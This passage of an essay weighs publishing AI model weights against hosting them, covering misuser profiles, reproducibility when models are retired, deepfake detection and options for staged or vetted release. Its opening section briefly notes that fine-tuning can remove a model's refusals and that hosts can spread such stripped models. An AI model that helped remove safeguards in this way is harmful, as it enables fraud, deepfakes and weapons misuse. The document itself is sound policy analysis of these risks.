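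However, the largest open-weight models favour well-resourced actors, as Tse and colleagues argue. The eight processors needed to run a compressed Llama 3.1 405B cost about $200,000. Running the model also takes someone who can split it across the processors and keep it working, and removing its refusals reliably requires knowing how to fine-tune it. A state agency can hire people with these skills, but a lone extremist probably can't.

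Money is less of a barrier if the attacker rents the processors. At an assumed price of $3 an hour each, renting eight for a 90-minute attack like the one in Argentina would cost $36. The attacker would still need the skill to set up the model.

A third-party host also removes the hardware requirement, so a person with a laptop can query a model too large to run on it. Tse and colleagues also point out that a maliciously fine-tuned version can spread once one person has made it. One expert could remove a model's refusals, and one host could offer the result to thousands of customers who have neither the hardware nor the expertise. Large models therefore favour the well-resourced only when users have to run the weights themselves.

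If the host screens its customers as strictly as a closed service would, the hardware barrier still protects against anyone the host turns away. The barrier fails when some host knowingly allows misuse or doesn't look for it.

Many misusers also don't need the largest model. The attackers CrowdStrike described did well enough with older ones. Small models also keep improving: Epoch AI reported in August 2025 that a single gaming processor costing less than $2,500 could run models as good as the best available six to twelve months earlier. A model's size therefore delays access to a given level of ability by perhaps a year, which is useful if defenders use that time to prepare.

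### Classifying the people who might misuse a model

"Well-resourced" can mean having money, skill or a laboratory, so a test that doesn't specify which is hard to interpret. Zhang found that developers often don't state their assumptions about misusers, or define them inconsistently. He proposes describing each type of misuser by six attributes before testing begins, as medical researchers register their analysis plans before a trial. He grades each attribute in tiers based on research into terrorism, biosecurity and cybersecurity. The table applies the attributes to three invented cases.

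| Attribute | Student working alone | Phone-scam gang | State weapons programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Can install software | Low | Can fine-tune large models |
| Prior domain knowledge | None | Years of running scams | Expert |
| Organisational capacity | One person | A dozen callers | Hundreds of staff |
| Operational infrastructure | A laptop | Call lists and bank accounts | Laboratories and servers |
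| Financial capacity | Hundreds of dollars | Tens of thousands | Millions |
| Time horizon | Weeks | Months | Years |

The form of release affects a fraud gang, a state programme and a student differently. The gang lacks only a convincing voice, which it can buy from a website. The state programme can run the largest published weights in secret, and might value the secrecy more than the model. The student gets the most technical help from a hosted service, but in biology would still lack a laboratory and the skill to use one.

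The attributes also show how narrow the existing evidence is. Hong and colleagues studied people like the student, but supplied the laboratory. Their result is no reassurance about the state programme, the kind of actor Anthropic was worried about. In its worst-case tests, OpenAI assumed a misuser capable of advanced fine-tuning, but it measured the resulting model rather than what such a person could accomplish with it.

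Tse and colleagues list four things to assess before a release: the source of the threat, the setting in which people will use the model, the model's dangerous abilities, and how well society could withstand an attack. Because nobody controls where published weights end up, they recommend that developers of open models start taking precautions at a lower level of ability than developers of closed ones.

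In the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026, Casper, Kamachee and two co-authors look beyond the attacker to how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a cyber, biological or chemical attack. It ends with nine predictions that later events could prove wrong. Including distributors makes sense, because a company that hosts or passes on someone else's model can change which of Zhang's six attributes an attacker needs.

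## The case for publishing: reproducibility, defence and shared control

Being able to download Darkroom lets a forger alter it in private, but it also lets a scientist examine how it works. Supporters of publication argue that science depends on it and that it helps defenders at least as much as attackers. They add that withholding a model achieves little when someone else will publish a similar one, and that hosting leaves a few companies in control of everyone's tools.

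### What scientists need to repeat a result

How much of a model a scientist needs depends on what she wants to check. The table uses Herbal, the model that makes botanical drawings, as an example.

| What she wants to do | What she needs |
|---|---|
| Check the statistics in the laboratory's report | The paper and the saved drawings |
| Build a similar model independently | A detailed paper, plates and computing; the code saves time |
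| Repeat a test of how well Herbal draws ferns | The same version of Herbal, as weights or on a service |
| Study how Herbal works internally, or how easily fine-tuning removes a safeguard | The weights |
| Find out whether the test drawings were among the training plates | The training data |
| Train Herbal again from the beginning | The code, the data and the computing |

Publishing weights therefore doesn't meet every scientific need, and Özcan and colleagues point out that the word "open" often overstates how transparent a release is. But a scientist who has the weights can still run the same model in ten years, which a hosted service doesn't guarantee.

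OpenAI's *Deprecation Reminder* told developers that the image models DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3 would shut down on 12 May 2026, and suggested gpt-image-1-mini as one of two replacements. Three weeks after that date, OpenAI announced that gpt-image-1-mini would also shut down, on 1 December. Someone who had measured how often DALL-E 3 drew doctors as men can still analyse the saved pictures, but can't generate new ones with the model.

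In *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026) searched the abstracts of biomedical papers published from 2022 to March 2026 and found 8,931 mentions of the 50 most common language models. In 42% of these, the developer had retired the model before the paper appeared or was due to retire it within two years. All of these mentions were of commercial models, and they made up 54% of the mentions of commercial models with trackable versions. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 3.5 sixteen months after releasing it, and a third of the 172 papers that named it were published after its retirement.

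The 42% refers to papers at risk, not to failed attempts to repeat them. In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce 18 papers from two 2024 software engineering conferences. All 18 had used OpenAI's models and seemed to come with complete code and data. The team got only five to run and could not fully reproduce any of them. One paper had reported that GPT-4 correctly translated Python programs 79.9% of the time, but 15 repetitions gave a range of about 46% to 55%. The paper didn't state which version of GPT-4 was used, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from a change in the model. Most of the experiments in another paper used a model that OpenAI later retired, so nobody can repeat them.

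Retired models affected five of the 18 papers. Missing files and problems with the versions of other software each affected six. The 18 came from a wider set of 85 papers, 50 of which had published no code or data, or too little to use. Researchers could therefore fix much of the problem by publishing their own files, whatever the model's developer does.

Publishing weights also helps less if researchers depend on someone else to run them. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (Sarkar, 2026) used a commercial host to run eight open models, which listed the rules in a set of prompts. The host withdrew four of the models within ten weeks. Another researcher could still download the weights and run them elsewhere, which nobody can do with DALL-E 3, but would need the hardware. In 72% of the combinations of model and prompt, repeated runs did not always find the same set of rules, so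 even with the same model, a scientist should expect to reproduce an average rather than an exact output.

Supporters of hosted models can reply that a service is enough for many of these checks, as long as the host keeps old versions available. OpenAI says a dated version of a model stays the same, although Angermeir and colleagues note that nobody has shown how well this holds in practice. A host could also keep retired versions running for researchers only.

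Wolfrath and colleagues recommend using open-weight models and storing the weights with the paper when results must stay repeatable for years, as in clinical guidelines. *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2025) recommends that every study of a commercial model include at least one open model for comparison. To follow either recommendation, researchers need some good open models, but they don't need every developer to publish its best one.

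### When publication helps defenders

Publishing a model can reduce misuse if defenders learn more from the release than attackers do. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out the factors that determine whether this happens. It considers only deliberate misuse and leaves aside the other benefits of open science.

How much publication helps attackers depends on whether they can use the knowledge and whether they would have got it anyway, by discovering it or hearing it from one another. It helps most in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", where people can apply a piece of research but could not have done it themselves. Published weights matter most to people who can't afford to train a model, such as a gang that can install Darkroom but could never have built it.

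Defenders may already know what a publication reveals. If they don't, the benefit depends on how many people then work on a solution, whether an effective one exists, and how easily it can be distributed. Publishing a software flaw favours defenders on all these points. The software's maker can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers would probably have found the flaw anyway.

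Publication helps defenders less in other fields. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from a single ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the locks in every affected building, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. Publishing how to enrich uranium would have been worse still, because a centrifuge design doesn't help anyone defend against nuclear weapons.

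Shevlane and Dafoe found that AI researchers had borrowed their arguments from computer security without checking whether the conditions were the same. In 2019, researchers at the University of Washington built Grover, a language model that wrote fake news, to study the threat. They reasoned that malicious people could easily build their own version and that defenders needed to understand the attack. They published the code, sent the weights of the larger versions to researchers who asked by email, and released those weights to everyone several months later.

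The analogy is imperfect because AI misuse often exploits social habits, which nobody can patch overnight. Criminals have used a cloned voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone, exploiting people's habit of recognising one another by voice, which is too useful to give up. Detection software might help, but somebody would have to run it on private calls. If a telephone company checked a million calls a day, ten of which used a cloned voice, and its software wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary calls, it would raise about 10,000 false alarms a day to catch at most ten scams.

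Defensive research can also help attackers. The Grover team built a detector for articles generated by their model, then used it as a filter, keeping only the articles it failed to flag. These were harder to detect until the team trained the detector on many of them. A propagandist with a copy of the detector could filter articles the same way.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse on balance in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They support this with argument rather than measurements, and the answer varies with the kind of misuse. The comparison with software flaws holds quite well when attackers use models to break into computers, because patches exist. However, the attacks that the NCSC reported in November 2026 mostly exploited known weaknesses that organisations had not fixed, so the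 obstacle there was getting organisations to apply the fixes.

The argument also depends on who the defenders are. A company like Facebook gains little from someone else's publication because it employs enough AI researchers to make most of these discoveries itself, but a newspaper that wants to check a photograph gains much more.

### Detectors and unfamiliar generators

Deepfake detection is a good test of the defensive argument, because researchers can use a published generator to make as many examples as they like of the images they want to detect. These examples help against new generators only if a detector trained on images from known generators also works on images from new ones.

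In *μFlow*, Pontorno, Litrico and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on faces from one group of generators and tested them on faces from the other two groups. One group was generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older type of image generator. The other two were open and closed diffusion models, the newer type that includes Stable Diffusion. The table shows how often a 2025 detector called D³ was right, followed by the team's own detector, μFlow.

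| Detector and training images | Tested on GANs | Tested on closed diffusion models | Tested on open diffusion models |
|---|---|---|---|
| D³, real faces and GANs | – | 80.5% | 81.3% |
| D³, real faces and closed diffusion models | 75.1% | – | 98.6% |
| D³, real faces and open diffusion models | 71.1% | 99.7% | – |
| μFlow, real faces only | 90.3% | 96.8% | 96.9% |

After training on published diffusion models, D³ recognised faces from closed ones almost perfectly. This may be partly because the open group included Flux.1 and the closed group included a later Flux model from the same company. But training on closed models worked nearly as well for recognising faces from open ones, so a researcher who can get images from a hosted service may not need the model's weights. μFlow trained without any generated images. D³ failed when it was tested on a different type of generator from the one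 it was trained on, and the next new type could make it fail again no matter how many of today's models are open.

Those results come from high-quality pictures of faces. Pictures that circulate online have usually been compressed and resized, which can destroy the traces detectors rely on. Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2026) tested this in *REALIS* with images from 42 generators, 33 of them open. They applied one to five alterations, such as blurring or repeated compression, to each test image.

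Detectors were scored by AUC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real picture. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. On the hardest altered images from open generators, the best existing detector scored 0.550. A different detector did best after retraining on recent open generators, rising from 0.422 to 0.752, so having recent generators to learn from made a large difference. But it still rated a fake as less suspicious than a real picture about one time in four.

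Published weights are especially convenient for research that needs millions of images. Gushchin and colleagues generated about 8.4 million images before filtering them. At an assumed price of four cents each, a hosted service would have charged $336,000. *Community Forensics* (2024) used 2.7 million images from 4,803 models and found that training on more generators, and more varied ones, helps detectors recognise images from unfamiliar generators. Nobody could collect images from so many models if a handful of companies ran them all.

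Published models that don't generate images also help with detection. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector built on DINOv3, a published model that turns pictures into numerical descriptions. The detector reached an average AUC of 0.974 on images from 14 generators absent from its training data. A laboratory could publish a model like DINOv3 and still withhold its image generator, so defenders would keep much of what they need.

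But high scores in such tests can be misleading. In *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?*, Pagon, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained a very simple classifier on real videos and the output of one open video generator. It averaged 0.885 across 31 generators, better than all but two of the specialised detectors they compared it with. They suspect that high scores reflect a general understanding of video more than an ability to spot fakes. The classifier's scores for individual generators ranged from 0.63 to a perfect 1, and the lowest was for Wan, to which Cui and colleagues traced most of the 4chan videos. Defenders can train detectors on Wan's output because its weights are public, but the benefit depends on someone doing that training.

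Deepfakes from social media are even harder to detect. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) cites a test on fakes that circulated in 2024, in which open-source detectors lost roughly half their AUC, leaving any that started near 1 no better than guessing. No commercial system reached 90% accuracy. A perfect detector would do little for the victims of sexual deepfakes, which do harm without deceiving anyone.

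Published generators help people who build detectors, but the detectors are not yet good enough to offset how much the same generators help people who misuse them. The defensive case for publishing is stronger for fakes that must deceive someone to work, and for defenders such as social networks that can check every upload in one place.

### If someone else will publish anyway

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but held back the larger versions because it feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Two master's students at Brown University then built and published their own version, partly to show that withholding was futile. They argued that if they could do it, a malicious group could too. The face-swap developers whom Widder and colleagues interviewed similarly saw little point in adding a filter that anyone could delete.

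The students showed that replication was possible, but most misusers don't have their training in machine learning. A state propaganda office may well be able to rebuild a model from a paper, but an individual with a grudge can't. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against judging all attackers by the most capable ones.

Delay can also reduce misuse, even if it doesn't prevent it. Suppose that publishing Darkroom would lead 30 people to forge 20 pictures a month each, and that they have no substitute for it. If the laboratory withholds the weights and a rival publishes an equally good model nine months later, there are 5,400 fewer forgeries (30 × 20 × 9). The delay helps more if somebody uses it to prepare, for example by training a detector. If a similar open model already exists, withholding Darkroom achieves very little.

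Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ignore the possibility that somebody else will publish, and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. If ten laboratories each publish because the other nine probably will, each one's excuse is true, but the harm still happens. But no laboratory can make the others follow this advice, and one that breaks an agreement to hold back gains an advantage over those that keep it, which Ovadya and Whittlestone call the "defector problem". The argument that holding back is futile is therefore strong when one laboratory acts alone, but much weaker when a rule binds them all.

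### Who controls the models

The operator of a hosted model can decide who may use it, for what purpose and until when. When Anthropic switched off two models in June 2026, customers worldwide lost access to them. This control is useful for stopping customers who are planning cyberattacks, but it also means that a hospital abroad can lose a model it uses. In the biomedical papers that Wolfrath and colleagues examined, OpenAI's models accounted for 66% of all mentions, so OpenAI's decisions about when to retire models affect a large part of the field.

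Publication takes this power away from the developer. Özcan and colleagues cite nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects on GitHub in 2024, almost double the number a year earlier, with a surge of contributors from Asia, Africa and Latin America. Many of these contributors could not have trained a large model themselves. Openness also lets outsiders examine a model without asking its developer. Despite their doubts, Shevlane and Dafoe count this transparency among the benefits worth protecting.

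However, publishing weights gives people control only over a model that already exists. The developer still chooses what to train next and can stop publishing at any time. According to Özcan and colleagues, Meta published the weights of its most advanced models in 2025 without a public assessment against its own safety framework. Outsiders could therefore inspect the weights but not Meta's reasons for thinking the release was safe.

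Outside scrutiny doesn't always require a model's weights. Journalists and campaigners exposed Grok's sexualised images without access to the model, and their work added to the pressure on X to restrict it. But they relied on Grok posting its pictures publicly, and knew much less about what people made in the separate app.

Wider access to the models does not give more control to women whose photographs people alter. A woman can complain to a host about a picture, and a court can order the host to act, but she has nobody to complain to about a program on a stranger's computer. The argument about control is about who should be able to overrule whom, and the answer may differ between a language model that a hospital relies on and a generator used mainly to make sexual images.

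Ovadya and Whittlestone trace much of the disagreement to how soon people expect serious harm. Those who expect it soon may accept that a few laboratories hold more power, while those who consider it distant see little reason to. Ovadya and Whittlestone suggest having independent organisations manage release standards, so that the laboratories don't make the decisions alone.

### Choices between publishing and withholding

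Ovadya and Whittlestone sort a laboratory's options by content (what it releases), timing (when) and distribution (to whom).

| Choice | What it limits | What research keeps | What misusers lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the paper and code without weights | Content | The method | The trained model, unless they can pay to train one |
| Filter the training data, then publish the weights | Content | Everything except the missing ability | Abilities they can't restore themselves |
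| Release in stages | Timing | Everything, but later | Months of use |
| Share the weights with approved people | Distribution | Everything, for those approved | Access, until somebody leaks a copy |
| Offer research access through a service | Content and distribution | Tests of how the model responds | Privacy, and the freedom to alter the model |

These entries follow from how each arrangement works, but there is little evidence on how much misuse each one prevents in practice.

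Publishing the method but withholding the weights excludes researchers and forgers who can't afford to train the model, such as doctoral students. Well-funded researchers and forgers can still train one from the published method. This option suits a model that is expensive to train and whose main scientific interest is its method. It is a poor choice for research on safeguards, which requires the trained model.

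Filtering the training data hinders research the least. It did little to keep Wan from producing pornography, but it should work better for specialised biology, where the missing material is harder to find.

OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 is the best-known attempt to use timing. OpenAI called it "an experiment in responsible disclosure". Responsible disclosure is a computer security practice in which researchers warn a software maker privately before they publish a flaw. One of the Brown students objected that such delays often last only about a month, whereas OpenAI's lasted several. A month is long enough in computer security because patches are quick to write, but if defences against fake text take longer to develop, a useful delay would have to be longer too. The effect of the GPT-2 delay is hard to judge because nobody can observe how people would have used the larger versions if OpenAI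 had released them immediately.

A laboratory can also tie a release to an event instead of a date. For example, it might keep Darkroom's weights private until another group publishes an equally capable model. This is a good answer to the futility argument, because the laboratory loses only some time if a rival does publish, and it avoids releasing the weights on a wrong prediction if none does.

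Vetted access depends on who does the vetting and how many people they approve. Ovadya and Whittlestone describe researchers who tried to identify malicious applicants by searching for their names on Google. Ovadya and Whittlestone propose that auditors certify people and organisations at different safety levels, so that each laboratory doesn't have to investigate every applicant.

Even careful vetting becomes less effective as the number of recipients grows. If each recipient has a 1% chance of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak is 18% with 20 recipients and over 99% with 500. Meta's first LLaMA model leaked this way, and a leak is as permanent as publication. Sharing weights with vetted recipients is therefore practical for a small group of testers, but not for a whole scientific field.

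Research access through a service avoids that problem because the weights never leave the host. The host could let approved researchers make more requests than ordinary customers, test the safeguards without losing their accounts, and use versions it has withdrawn from everyone else. If someone took over a researcher's account to misuse the model, they would still leave records, and the host could close the account.

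A host decides who may study its model, and might turn away its critics. A public archive could reduce this problem by storing retired models and running approved tests on them, so a study of DALL-E 3 would not depend on OpenAI keeping it available. The archive would have to keep the weights secure and pay for the processors. Researchers who need to examine or alter the weights directly would still need an open model, or permission to work inside the archive.

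A laboratory can combine these choices. For Darkroom, it could publish the paper and a detector at once, offer research access to the full model, and publish the weights of a smaller version that makes unconvincing pictures of people. Historians repairing old photographs would get less than they wanted. The man with a grudge would have to use the monitored service, look for another open model, or go back to photo-editing software.
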